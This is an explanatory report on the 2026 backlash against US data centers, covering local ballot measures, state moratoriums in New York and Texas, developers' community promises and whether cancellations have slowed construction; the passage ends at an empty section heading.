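Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*, reports that only 8 percent of opponents live near a data center. That figure comes from a survey of 6,872 registered voters by the advisory firm Milltown Partners, and it mostly measures what people know about their surroundings. Only 23 percent of respondents thought there might be a data center near their home, including 8 percent who were sure, but the Pew Research Center found that about 38 percent of Americans live within five miles of one. Evidently, many people who live that close don't know the data center is there or don't consider five miles near.

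Bove gives 8 percent both as the share of opponents who live near a data center and as the share of all respondents who are sure they do. If both figures are right, opponents are no more likely than other respondents to live near one. That would agree with Pew's finding that proximity has little effect on people's opinions.

Voters in the Milltown survey also had different priorities from the residents at zoning hearings, who complain most about water. Of those surveyed, 67 percent cited rising energy bills, 59 percent the worry that companies would keep the gains from AI, and about half the local environment. Miquel Vila of Data Center Watch told Bove that some people now oppose data centers because they oppose AI and see construction as the place to stop it. Developers can't win those people over by making a data center quieter.

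#### Are the parties different?

Politicians have split along party lines more clearly than voters have. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Republicans had largely followed President Donald Trump in supporting data centers and had only recently begun to raise concerns as they heard from angry supporters. Trump was still defending the industry in August, according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026). But Texas's Republican governor halted grid connections, and Maine's Democratic governor vetoed a moratorium.

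### What did voters decide on November 3?

Miklian counts 42 ballot questions about data centers on November 3, 2026, in 39 jurisdictions across eight states. The side that wanted to restrict or reject data centers won all of them, with between 60.1 and 88.3 percent of the vote and a median of 77.2 percent.

Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. Ballotpedia, an election reference site, also lists 41 and reports that voters favored limits in 40 of them. Miklian's count differs mainly because it includes only questions specifically about data centers, which excludes a measure in Harwood, North Dakota, that covered large industrial developments in general. Harwood was the industry's only win and the only measure in North Dakota.

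That still leaves Ballotpedia with nine states to Miklian's eight, so Miklian must also have left out at least one measure in another state. To reach 42, he must have included at least three questions that Ballotpedia didn't. Redbud Consulting, which ran a results tracker, uses a rule close to Miklian's. It includes a measure if "the question itself is about data centers", according to its *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

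#### What the measures do

Voters approved 27 measures that restrict data centers or express opposition to them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Five are full bans, three of them in Ohio, and 12 are partial bans. Three towns in Maine adopted six-month moratoriums. In the other 13 contests that went against the industry, voters presumably rejected a proposal to allow or endorse data centers. Miklian's list also has 13 rejected proposals, including a land-use question in Boulder City, Nevada, and four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio.

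Full bans aren't always easy to tell from partial ones. Trapnell lists five Ohio cities that approved full bans, two more than Bonatesta lists. Other Ohio cities banned only data centers that use more than 25 MW, which still rules out anything close to hyperscale.

Ten of Miklian's 42 questions were advisory, so their results aren't binding. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, therefore overstates the results by writing that voters everywhere but Harwood either banned construction or halted all planned facilities. Miklian's abstract is also imprecise in saying that voters rejected 42 data center proposals, because 29 of the questions proposed restrictions, which voters approved.

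Meta plans a data center of up to 1.4 GW in Piqua, Ohio, a city of 20,000. Residents recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project, Stanciuc reports, and Trapnell lists Piqua among the cities that approved an outright ban. Whether the ban can stop Meta will depend on which approvals the company already has.

#### How representative are the results?

These towns aren't a random sample. Mahoney reports that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives. People collect signatures where their neighbors are already angry, so a median of 77 percent doesn't mean that 77 percent of the country would vote for a ban, although it is very close to the exit poll result.

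The results are better evidence that the opposition was local and about as strong in Republican places as in Democratic ones. The voters lived in the towns concerned, so distant critics of AI can't explain the margins. Miklian could match 38 of the 39 jurisdictions to the 2024 presidential vote, and 29 of them had voted Republican. In Trenton, Ohio, where Trump won 77.0 percent of the two-party vote, 79.7 percent voted for the restrictive side. In Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris won 64.7 percent, 82.4 percent did.

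#### Harwood

Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a proposed amendment on future large developments by 325 to 105, according to Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. The amendment would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved such projects. The result is weak evidence of whether people there like data centers, because nothing on the ballot would have affected the Applied Digital campus, for which the city council had rezoned 320 acres in September 2025.

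The mayor, Blake Hankey, opposed the amendment because it would also have applied to other businesses and been expensive for such a small city. Mike Swartz, who campaigned for it, said the speed of the Applied Digital project had "blindsided" residents. The vote against the amendment, which would have added paperwork, was a modest win for the industry.

#### Other votes in 2026

The industry had also lost earlier votes. In an early test in April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, added hurdles to data center development, as Krawczyk describes in *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*. City officials there now need voters' approval for tax incentives, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state and local policy. By mid-November, voters had gone against data centers in 46 of the 47 measures decided that year, as McCauley (2026) reports in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data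 centers in 2026*.

McCauley lists four more measures for December. Clarksville, Arkansas, was due to vote on December 1 on two ordinances that authorize up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center, along with agreed payments in place of taxes. Defeating them would remove the project's financing plan but wouldn't prohibit construction. Hollis, Maine, votes on a 180-day moratorium on December 8, and Mandan, North Dakota, votes a week later on a ban on data centers of 25 MW and above.

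### Did data centers change who won?

Data centers had already come up in the November 2025 elections, when Democrats won the governorships of Virginia and New Jersey and seats on Georgia's utility commission. Abigail Spanberger, who won in Virginia, had campaigned on data centers' demand for energy. Goldman (2025) suggested in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* that AI infrastructure could be a sleeper issue in the midterms.

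A year later, data centers were a prominent election issue. Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a moratorium, unseated Governor Greg Abbott in Texas. Democrats who had campaigned against the build-out also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia. In the Ohio Senate race, Sherrod Brown called the Republican incumbent "the face of data centers" and beat him. In the NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

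Heatmap News' *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) argues that data centers probably didn't change many votes, though it accepts that they were central to the Democrats' message. An analysis by the Tech Oversight Project, a group run by former Democratic staffers, found paid ads with "tech accountability" messages in 136 federal and gubernatorial races. These included races for 74 percent of the House seats that the Democrats' campaign committee was trying to flip. Many of the ads accused Republicans of cutting data centers' taxes, taking donations from developers, or owning developers' stock.

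But the ads show only what campaigns thought would work. They were also so common in competitive races that few similar races without them exist for comparison. And "tech accountability" covers more than data centers.

The exit poll doesn't settle the question either, because a voter who has chosen Democrats for 20 years can sincerely call data centers a major factor even if the issue didn't change their vote. Democrats were also gaining across the country, so Hinojosa might have won on another platform. Bonatesta's newsletter reported that the party would control a majority of state legislative chambers for the first time since 2010. Abbott had also halted grid connections and permits before the election, so the two candidates differed less on the issue than it appeared.

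Miklian's ballot results give Heatmap's argument some support. People in heavily Republican towns voted against data centers by large margins, and a local ballot measure let them do so without changing parties. It isn't known how the same people voted for Congress. A better test would compare the swing since 2024 in precincts near a disputed project with the swing in similar precincts without one.

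Heatmap is probably right about general elections, where party loyalty decides most votes. Data Center Watch similarly found limited evidence in September that the issue consistently decides elections. The issue should matter more in primaries and recalls, where a candidate's party is less of a guide. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that candidates in several states have blamed their defeats on their support for a data center, although losing candidates' explanations aren't the most reliable evidence of why they lost.

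AI and data center stocks fell sharply after the election because investors expected the winners to keep their promises.

### From 300 bills to one veto

State lawmakers had filed more than 300 data center bills by mid-February 2026. Miklian's file of state policies covers a longer period and has 438. Most would not have paused construction. Data Center Watch describes measures on tax exemptions, utility costs and nondisclosure agreements in both Republican-run and Democratic-run states.

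Proposals for a pause spread from at least 11 states in May to 14 in July and at least 15 in September. Heatmap News predicted in *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) that few if any of those bills would become law soon. The two statewide pauses in force by then, in New York and Texas, both came from governors.

Maine came closest to enacting a statewide pause on new data centers. In April 2026 its legislature approved an 18-month pause on those above 20 MW, during which a council would study their effects on the grid, electricity prices and the environment. Governor Janet Mills wanted an exemption for a project in Jay, a town that had struggled since its mill closed. Lawmakers refused, so she vetoed the bill, and they failed to override the veto.

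The state did end its tax incentives for data centers and set up an advisory council. Towns have adopted their own pauses, including the three that voters approved in November.

### What does New York's order cover?

Governor Kathy Hochul's executive order of July 14, 2026 made New York the first state with a statewide data center moratorium. For up to a year, the order pauses state permits for new data centers that need more than 50 MW. Meanwhile, the Department of Public Service is to study data centers' environmental effects and open a proceeding to make them "either pay more for their energy or supply their own," according to *New York governor orders first statewide data center moratorium* (Brown, 2026). The order is part of a package under which the state would also reconsider developers' tax incentives and have them contribute to grid upgrades.

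The order's main exemption is for data centers of 50 MW or less, so a developer could in principle still get permits by staying just below the limit. The order also stops only new permits, so a data center that already had its state permits should be able to go ahead.

New York's legislature had passed a more extensive moratorium bill in June. Governor Hochul's office called it complex and said it needed more work, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). An executive order takes effect immediately, but a governor can also withdraw it without anyone else's approval.

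New York's pause has probably had only a modest practical effect so far. The state hasn't attracted the biggest hyperscale campuses. More than 12 GW of large projects were seeking grid connections there when Hochul signed the order, but that total includes factories and other large users. Many of the requests may also be speculative, as in other states. The pause should end by July 2027 unless the state extends it.

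### Is there really a moratorium in Texas?

About a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned in the United States is due to be built in Texas, according to a CNN figure cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). On August 3, Governor Abbott ordered the state's utility commission and its grid operator, ERCOT, to audit the data centers waiting to connect to the grid and to approve none until the audit was finished.

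In Texas, data center developers have to disclose who owns the project, which tax breaks it will get, how much power and water it will use, and how they will limit the effects on neighbors. Cobler (2026) reports in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* that the grid operator must refuse to connect any project that fails the state's audit. Governor Greg Abbott said the audit was necessary because some data centers hadn't complied with an earlier state survey of their water and power use.

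The August order covered grid connections, which a developer that planned to generate its own power didn't need. Heatmap's early September description of it as a full statewide block on data center permits therefore wasn't quite right. On September 21, Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to halt data center permits, Stanciuc reports. That made it much harder to avoid the grid, because gas turbines need air permits. The halt lasts until the audit is done, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

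Together, the two orders amount to a short moratorium on most large new projects. Work has continued on campuses already under way. In November, the sites under construction included the 1,820 MW Stargate Frontier and a 6,400 MW campus meant mostly for Anthropic.

#### A shrinking audit

When Abbott announced the audit, the grid operator was tracking more than 1,800 large projects requesting over 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record demand. Less than two weeks later, the audit covered at most 300 projects (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). By mid-September, the plan was to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). The state may have decided to focus on projects with a serious chance of connecting.

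*Data center audit lacks specifics* (Cobler, 2026) reports that some policy experts doubted the audit would do much to slow growth. Industry leaders praised the audit. They may have been making the best of a bad situation, but a developer with land, money and a tenant would benefit if the audit removed speculative projects ahead of it in line.

#### What happens next

Walton (2026) reports in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* that the grid operator expected to finish the audit in December. So Abbott's pause could end only weeks before Hinojosa takes office in January. She has promised an "immediate moratorium" until the legislature passes protections for Texans. She wants the new laws to require data center companies to hire union labor and stop using nondisclosure agreements.

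The legislative session that could pass those laws ends in mid-2027, so her pause might last about half a year, or longer if lawmakers don't agree. Cleanview, an energy data company, estimates that the pause could affect up to 88.4 GW of planned projects, depending on how she carries it out. She could also make lawmakers less likely to act if the industry's allies think they can outlast her.

### Where might other pauses come from?

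Kelly Ayotte, the Republican governor of New Hampshire, said in August that she supported a moratorium, and she reportedly plans to propose one in her next budget. Heatmap rated a pause there very likely. It would have little effect on the industry, since New Hampshire has almost no data centers and Heatmap knew of only two disputed projects, both already canceled. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, a Democrat, also called for a statewide pause. A pause in Arizona would affect the industry more, because developers are planning large campuses around Phoenix.

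Voters may also decide directly whether to restrict data centers. An Ohio group called Conserve Ohio wants a constitutional amendment to ban new data centers above 25 MW. Unlike a moratorium, the ban would have no end date. The group needed 413,487 valid signatures by July 1 to reach the November 2026 ballot, but announced in June that it would aim for 2027 instead, according to Ballotpedia. A milder initiative proposed in Massachusetts would require developers to show that their projects won't drive up costs or harm communities.

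| Place | Measure | What it would do or does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | Legislature's bill | Pause data centers above 20 MW for 18 months | Vetoed in April; override failed |
| New York | Governor's order of July 14 | Pauses state permits above 50 MW for up to a year | In force |
| Texas | Governor's orders of August 3 and September 21 | Pause grid connections and environmental permits during an audit | Audit due to finish in December |
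| Texas | Governor-elect's pledge | Pause data centers until new laws pass | She takes office in January |
| New Hampshire | Governor's proposal | Pause data centers statewide | Planned for the next budget |
| Ohio | Citizens' constitutional amendment | Ban data centers above 25 MW | Aiming for the 2027 ballot |

### Can a state overrule a town that says no?

States can also take the decision away from local governments, which generally have only the powers that state law gives them. Miklian notes that states have used this power, called preemption, more as towns and cities have adopted policies that state legislators dislike, and that planning researchers see the same conflict developing over data centers.

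West Virginia went furthest early on in limiting local control. Its House Bill 2014, passed in 2025, barred counties and cities from applying their zoning, noise and other land-use rules to data centers that the state certifies as "high impact". For a certified project, residents have no rezoning vote to influence, and a local moratorium has no effect. They would have to persuade the legislature or the state agency that certifies projects.

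The November ballot results make such laws riskier to propose, because a legislator who votes to override local bans would be overruling majorities of 60 to 88 percent, often in Republican towns. But lawmakers from districts without a dispute may not worry much about this risk, and some states will want the investment that others are turning away.

A statewide moratorium also overrides local control. Jay wanted the data center that Maine's bill would have blocked. Hochul's Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, objected to her order partly because he thought local governments should be free to make deals with technology companies. People who favor local control can therefore support or oppose a statewide pause, depending on what their own town wants.

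### What has Washington done?

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have pushed legislation to temporarily ban data center construction nationwide. Congress hasn't passed it, and any bill still pending when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Even if the new Congress passed a ban, Trump could veto it.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, which directed agencies to speed up environmental reviews and make federal land available for data centers. The order left zoning to local governments. Trump has also called the opposition to data centers a "China PR thing", a claim that experts told PolitiFact was exaggerated.

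### The arguments over statewide pauses

Supporters mainly want time to write rules before the next campus gets its permits. Hochul said data centers threatened to raise bills and deplete natural resources, and Mayes cited strain on the grid and cuts to Arizona's water supply. Hinojosa complained that residents "have no say". Some of her supporters also see the issue as one of fairness. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes an organizer in El Paso as saying that rural Texans saw the state closing schools while "giving billions to data centers."

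The best argument for state action is that some of the problems cross county lines. A county board can keep noise away from its residents, but it can't protect them from higher electricity bills if the project moves to the next county. A statewide pause prevents that move, but the project could still go to another state in the same power market, such as PJM.

Opponents of pauses say they reduce employment and help China in the AI race. The jobs argument is weak for an ordinary data center, which employs few people once it is built. It is stronger in a place like Jay, where the alternative may be an empty mill. The China argument depends on how much construction a pause prevents rather than moves elsewhere. A pause in New Hampshire would not affect national capacity, but a long one in Texas might, because developers couldn't quickly find that much land and power elsewhere. Goldman Sachs estimates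 that the states likely to restrict data centers have about 45 percent of planned US capacity, according to Stanciuc.

The research firm BloombergNEF warned that the Texas audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centers and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). At Epoch AI's figure of $29 billion per gigawatt, building all 49.8 GW would cost about $1.4 trillion, so $15 billion would add about 1 percent. A well-funded company could absorb that, but a speculator who pays every month to keep an option on the land might not be able to.

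The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026) takes a more conciliatory line than most critics. Lindsey Short, the association's energy director, said Ohio shouldn't "slam the door on major technology investment," but added that people had reasons to be frustrated. Her objection is strongest against Ohio's proposed amendment, which would treat a 30 MW data center that pays all its costs the same as a gigawatt campus that doesn't. It is weaker against a one-year pause, if the state uses the year to write the rules.

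## How have developers responded, and is construction slowing?

Developers have promised to cover more of their own costs, tell residents about projects sooner and give more money to the places where they build. So far, little evidence shows that these promises win people over. But construction isn't slowing. Companies had about 66 GW of data centers under construction in North America in mid-2026, nearly twice as much as at the end of 2025. That figure can't yet reflect most of the projects local governments refused in 2026, because few of those would have opened before 2028.

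### What did Microsoft promise?

Microsoft published the most detailed set of promises on January 13, 2026, in *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure*. It made five commitments to the US communities where it has data centers:

1. It will ask utilities and regulators to set its electricity rates high enough to cover the full cost of serving it.
2. It will improve the water efficiency of its data centers by 40 percent by 2030, and return more water to each local water district than it takes out.
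3. It will train local people for construction and operating jobs, partly through an agreement with the building trades unions.
4. It won't ask local governments to lower its property taxes.
5. It will pay for AI training and support nonprofits near its data centers.

Microsoft's plan applies to data centers that it builds, owns and operates, but large technology companies also lease many data centers from specialist developers. *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (Steele, 2026) reports figures from the real estate firm JLL: of the 66 GW under construction, the future occupants own 28 GW. If every company made Microsoft's promises on the same terms, the promises would cover about 42 percent of that capacity.

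Microsoft's electricity promise deals with the costs that a utility assigns to the company. It doesn't stop a large new buyer from raising the price in a wholesale auction, which is the main problem in PJM. New power plants would help limit that increase, and Microsoft says it has contracted for 7.9 GW of new generation in the main Midwestern power market, more than double what it uses there.

Microsoft now promises not to ask for local property tax breaks for its data centers. It received a $14.5 million tax break for a data center in Palmetto, Georgia, in 2020 and a $75 million one in Union City in 2024, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). The promise does not cover state sales tax exemptions.

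#### Has Microsoft kept its promises?

Microsoft aimed to carry out the plan in the first half of 2026. It has since acted on secrecy, water and taxes, although much of the evidence comes from the company.

In March it announced in *Putting communities first* that it would stop using nondisclosure agreements with local governments and end existing ones. It still uses them when it buys land from private owners, GeekWire reported, and will try to keep some design and security details out of public records.

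Forgoing nondisclosure agreements may change less than it seems to, because a company can keep a plan quiet without one. Wisconsin Watch (2026) reported that Microsoft had not signed an agreement in Caledonia, Wisconsin, where it dropped a planned data center after residents objected. Yet Virginia Business reported that early secrecy was one of the reasons they objected. Blaine Halverson, a leading opponent of a data center in Menomonie, Wisconsin, told Wisconsin Watch that he wanted companies to be available to answer the public's questions from the beginning.

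Priest and Solomon (2026) report in *Inside Microsoft's two-decade push to cut water intensity while scaling for growth* that Microsoft's data centers withdrew 25 percent less water per megawatt in 2025 than in 2022. This is progress toward the 40 percent goal, but total withdrawals can still rise. If Microsoft doubled its capacity while cutting water per megawatt by 25 percent, it would withdraw 50 percent more water.

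Priest and Solomon, both Microsoft executives, also say the company replenished more water than it withdrew worldwide in its 2025 fiscal year, which ended about six months before Microsoft announced the plan. A worldwide total can't show whether each water district got back the water Microsoft withdrew from it, which is what Microsoft promised in the plan.

Microsoft's data centers used an average of 0.27 liters of water per kilowatt-hour in 2025. At that rate, a data center drawing a steady 100 MW would use about 170,000 gallons a day, more than nine times as much as the large office building in Cooley and Shimabuku's comparison. Microsoft's newest design uses closed-loop cooling and evaporates no water, so residents near a planned site need to know which design it would use.

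The clearest case of Microsoft giving up money is in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. A 2023 agreement entitled it to an incentive of up to $5 million a year. In September 2026 the village announced that Microsoft would redirect the money and that property owners would see the benefit on their next tax bill, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Microsoft Foregoes Data Center Incentive*. The January plan hadn't required this, because it concerned future requests for tax breaks.

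Faith groups in Indiana asked Microsoft for a binding commitment to put 1 percent of its data center costs into a community fund, and months later it hadn't replied, according to Barrientos in *Microsoft Silent After Church Groups Seek 1% of Data Center Costs*. A town could enforce an agreement like that in court, unlike Microsoft's January plan, which is voluntary and which the company expects to revise.

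### What have other developers changed?

By October, Google, Amazon and Meta were also promising less secrecy and more money for communities, according to *'It's impossible to build without them'* (Huamani, 2026). Sam Burleigh, who helped start an opposition group in Montour County, Pennsylvania, called the commitments "propaganda."

The payments vary widely. Meta has broken ground on a $10 billion data center in Indiana and will give $1 million a year for 20 years to a local fund that helps families with energy bills, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *"Good-Neighbor" Commitments for Data Centers* (2026). The total, $20 million, is 0.2 percent of the project's cost. The 1 percent that the faith groups wanted from Microsoft would be $100 million on a project of that size. Developers in Maryland have offered a $110 million package that includes a $30 million elementary school and a water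 reclamation system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Maryland data center developers offer residents biggest-ever US community benefits package*.

#### Smaller sites

Host Digital builds data centers of 20 to 100 MW, which its chief executive, Harmol Samra, calls "right-sized." In Heatmap News' *The Developer that Builds Local Support with ‘Right-sized’ Data Centers* (2026), Samra says the company never asks for tax breaks and often pays for local programs, such as AI training at a high school, before the data center starts paying property tax.

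Tulsa, Oklahoma, adopted a moratorium after Host Digital had bought a site there. The company asked for an exemption and got it by a vote of 9–0. Samra's account is the most encouraging for developers, but the site was unusually easy to defend because it was already a bitcoin mine, so converting it added little new demand for power.

A company that wants a gigawatt of computing in one place can't copy this approach. It would need at least ten of Host Digital's largest sites, or 50 of its smallest, and might have to win approval for each.

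#### Campaigns and lawsuits

Developers have also started to campaign for rezonings. Bisnow reports that consultants advise them to begin local outreach a year or more before the vote. Public relations firms organize town halls, recruit supporters and run dashboards that track local opinion. One firm, Milldam, screens possible sites for opposition so that its clients can avoid hostile places, which can reduce the number of disputes without reducing opposition.

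Some of the campaigning targets state lawmakers. In Maryland, Ilissa Miller, a consultant for the Quantum Loophole campus, helped persuade the state to lift its limits on backup generators by arguing that hospitals were allowed to have such generators.

Other developers are suing local opponents. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reported in August that AI companies had begun to win these cases. Lawsuits don't make projects more popular, but they can get data centers built, as one did in Saline Township, Michigan.

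### Do the promises reduce opposition?

Nobody appears to have shown that developers' promises and concessions reduce local opposition. Tulsa's council was won over, but Tract's offer of lower buildings and wider setbacks in Arizona persuaded neither of the cities that objected. Public opinion of data centers also seems to have worsened in 2026 while companies were making their promises. JLL reported in August that 79 percent of Americans supported US leadership in AI, but only 14 percent supported data center development in their own community.

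Such polls don't prove that the promises failed, since opinion might have been worse without them. Most respondents have also never dealt with a company that made such promises. A fairer test would be whether proposals with binding agreements won approval more often than similar proposals without them.

Secrecy still works for some developers, which may be why they are slow to give it up. Wisconsin Watch found that Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, signed a nondisclosure agreement more than a year before the public learned of a $1 billion data center that Meta is now building there. But in DeForest, where village staff worked with the developer QTS for at least seven months before a $12 billion project was announced, the village dropped the project the day after Wisconsin Watch reported on that earlier work.

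Companies can address complaints about bills and water by paying higher electricity rates and using closed-loop cooling, but even if they keep those promises, they won't satisfy a neighbor who wants the land to stay a farm.

### How do cancellations compare with spending?

Heatmap compared its $260 billion total for canceled projects with the more than $800 billion that the largest US technology companies expected to spend on data centers and AI in 2026. The first figure is about a third of the second. Lichtenberg made a similar comparison in May and concluded that blocked projects equaled 8 to 20 percent of one year's capital spending and that the companies could absorb this.

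That range matches the results of dividing two of Data Center Watch's totals, $64 billion and $156 billion, by the $785 billion that Moody's expected six companies to spend in 2026. The first total covers roughly two years and the second covers one. Both include delayed projects.

The more basic problem is that the ratio compares projects' total value with a single year's spending, but developers spend a campus's announced budget over several years. If they would have spent the $260 billion evenly over five years, the first-year loss is $52 billion, or 6.5 percent of $800 billion. Other adjustments raise the ratio.

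| Assumption | Canceled spending per year | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the full value in one year | $260 billion | $800 billion | 33% |
| Spread it over five years | $52 billion | $800 billion | 6.5% |
| Also leave out a quarter of the companies' spending as foreign | $52 billion | $600 billion | 9% |
| Spread it over five years, and compare buildings only with buildings | $52 billion | $280 billion | 19% |
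| The same, if half of the projects would have failed anyway | $26 billion | $280 billion | 9% |

The quarter spent abroad, the five years and the half that would have failed are illustrative assumptions. The $280 billion is based on Google's spending split. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Google spent about 35 percent of its technical infrastructure budget on data centers in the third quarter and the rest on servers and networking. Applying Google's share to every company is a rough guess, but if developers left servers out of a project's announced value, the figure for the companies' spending should exclude servers too.

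Spreading the loss over five years also makes less difference if cancellations continue. If opponents stopped another $260 billion of five-year projects every year, the overlapping losses would reach $260 billion a year by the fifth year.

The two figures cover different companies, and no adjustment can correct for that. Many canceled projects belonged to speculators or small developers and were never part of the technology companies' budgets. A technology company that leases a data center also doesn't report the full cost of building it as its own capital spending. Some of the technology companies' spending is also unrelated to AI. By Fitzgerald's figures, about a third of Amazon's third-quarter total was outside its cloud business.

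The spending figures show that the companies still want to build. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier, and they expected to spend $720 to $740 billion for the full year. Part of that growth comes from higher prices, so spending can rise much faster than construction. In May, Lichtenberg cited a forecast that memory chip prices would rise more than 50 percent in one quarter.

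### How much are companies building?

Measured in gigawatts, construction grew in 2026 and was still growing at the latest count.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| US capacity completed in a year | 6.4 GW in 2024; 8.5 GW in 2025 | 13.7 GW expected for 2026 |
| Under construction in North America | More than 35 GW at the end of 2025 | 66 GW in mid-2026 |
| Under construction in eight primary markets | About 6.0 GW at the end of 2025 | 7.5 GW in mid-2026 |
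| Share of US data centers opening on time | 72% historically | About 60% expected over the following year |

The figures for completed capacity and on-time openings come from Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (May 2026). Developers completed 2.2 GW of capacity in the first quarter of 2026, and the bank expected another 11.5 GW by the end of the year after allowing for delays. If that forecast is right, 2026 will be a record year for completed capacity by a wide margin.

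Sightline Climate's count for 2025 is lower, even though it covers the whole world. It found that nearly 6 GW came online that year, also a record. It tracks only data centers above 50 MW announced since 2024 (Sightline Climate, 2026), so it would miss smaller sites, as well as campuses announced before 2024 and finished in 2025.

JLL's total of 66 GW under construction compares with the firm's earlier figure of more than 35 GW, which GlobeSt (2026) reported in February. If JLL counted the same way both times, capacity under construction rose by about 30 GW in six months, even after subtracting the projects that opened. Companies had already leased or reserved 95 percent of the capacity under construction. CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026) gives a much smaller total, 7.5 GW, mainly because it covers only eight established markets, but that was also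 a record for those markets.

In October, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* also concluded that reports of cancellations and moratoriums were real but "not the whole story".

#### Canceled gigawatts

The canceled projects in Heatmap's $260 billion total would have provided about 9 GW at Epoch AI's cost of $29 billion per gigawatt, or 26 GW at the $10 billion per gigawatt of two Virginia projects. Either way, capacity under construction grew by more in six months than opponents stopped in nine months.

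Projects blocked in 2026 and data centers opening in 2026 are at different stages of development. Goldman Sachs says a data center typically takes 18 to 24 months to build once the developer has its permits, and in Maryland the steps between a rezoning and those permits take a year or more. A project that lost its rezoning vote in mid-2026 would probably have opened in 2029. Most of the data centers opening in 2026 got their local approvals before the surge in restrictions, so the number opening is a poor measure of the surge's effect.

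#### Late projects

Many projects are also running late. Axios reported in February that Sightline expected about 16 GW to open worldwide in 2026, but up to 11 GW of it showed no sign of construction. In July, Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, repeated the same figures and attributed them to Currence, Sightline's new name. The repeated figures don't show whether delays got better or worse in the first half of the year.

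Project delays don't necessarily mean that construction is slowing. If developers planned to complete 20 GW in a year and finished 12, they would miss their target by 40 percent but still exceed the previous year's 8.5 GW.

### What else holds construction back?

Goldman Sachs says shortages of equipment and labor are the most common causes of delay. CTVC's *The IPO boom is back, baby!*, published by Currence, calls power the bottleneck and estimates that about half of the announced US capacity will never be built. Korolov's *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (2026) likewise reported that power and other constraints were delaying more projects than moratoriums were.

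Labor is scarce because data centers compete for the same electricians and pipefitters as power plants and factories. Microsoft's January plan cites a construction industry estimate that the United States is short about 439,000 workers.

Chip supply is harder to judge. Moody's warned of a shortage, but BloombergNEF found more than enough chip manufacturing under way to meet demand, Latitude Media reported in July. The two may be describing different periods, since Moody's was worried about the near-term supply of memory and BloombergNEF was forecasting construction up to 2035.

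BloombergNEF also raised its forecast for US data centers in 2035 to 194 GW, from 106 GW in December, although local opposition had grown since then. The forecast rose because developers had proposed more projects, and BloombergNEF assumed they would complete them at historical rates. Mark Daly, who co-wrote the forecast, acknowledged that this could be "too generous." Most of the new projects had first-time developers, who are more likely to have trouble with land, power and financing.

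Developers could avoid the wait for a grid connection by building gas plants at data center sites. BloombergNEF counted 124 GW of announced capacity at such plants, but only a small share was under construction.

#### When does a refusal reduce the total?

A county's refusal reduces national construction only if approved sites are the scarcest thing developers need. Suppose developers have enough equipment and labor to build 15 GW a year, and approved sites with power for 25 GW. If opponents block 5 GW of those sites, developers can still build 15 GW by moving equipment and crews to other sites. If opponents block 12 GW, only 13 GW of sites remain, and construction falls by 2 GW.

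The evidence from 2026 fits the first case better. Shortages of power and equipment are limiting what developers can finish, though construction is still growing. But local opposition can worsen the power shortage. Sites with quick access to power are rare, so losing one sets the industry back more than losing an ordinary field. Some opponents also campaign against the transmission lines that would relieve the shortage.

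Goldman Sachs expects that the Mid-Atlantic, the central states and the Northwest may have to turn data centers away for lack of power, so a project there could win its rezoning and still not open.

### Where do blocked projects go?

Goldman Sachs reports that developers often apply in several regions at once and build only at the best site, so a developer that loses one site may already have others. In some cancellations, therefore, the developer is dropping a spare application as planned, and in others it moves the project to its second-choice site.

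After Microsoft left Caledonia, its president, Brad Smith, said, "It doesn't make sense to go where people don't want us," and that he planned to talk to other communities instead, according to Virginia Business. Microsoft kept building in Mount Pleasant, in the same county.

The trackers' totals can't show how often developers replace a canceled data center with another. Researchers who followed developers after a cancellation would still have to work out whether the next data center replaced the canceled one or would have been built anyway.

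According to JLL, newer markets, such as West Texas, Ohio, Louisiana and the Carolinas, have 77 percent of the capacity under construction. Goldman Sachs says that developers choose locations mainly for available power and how soon they can serve a customer, and both would favor these places even if nobody protested. JLL's figure therefore doesn't show that local opposition is driving developers away from places like Northern Virginia.

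#### What does moving cost?

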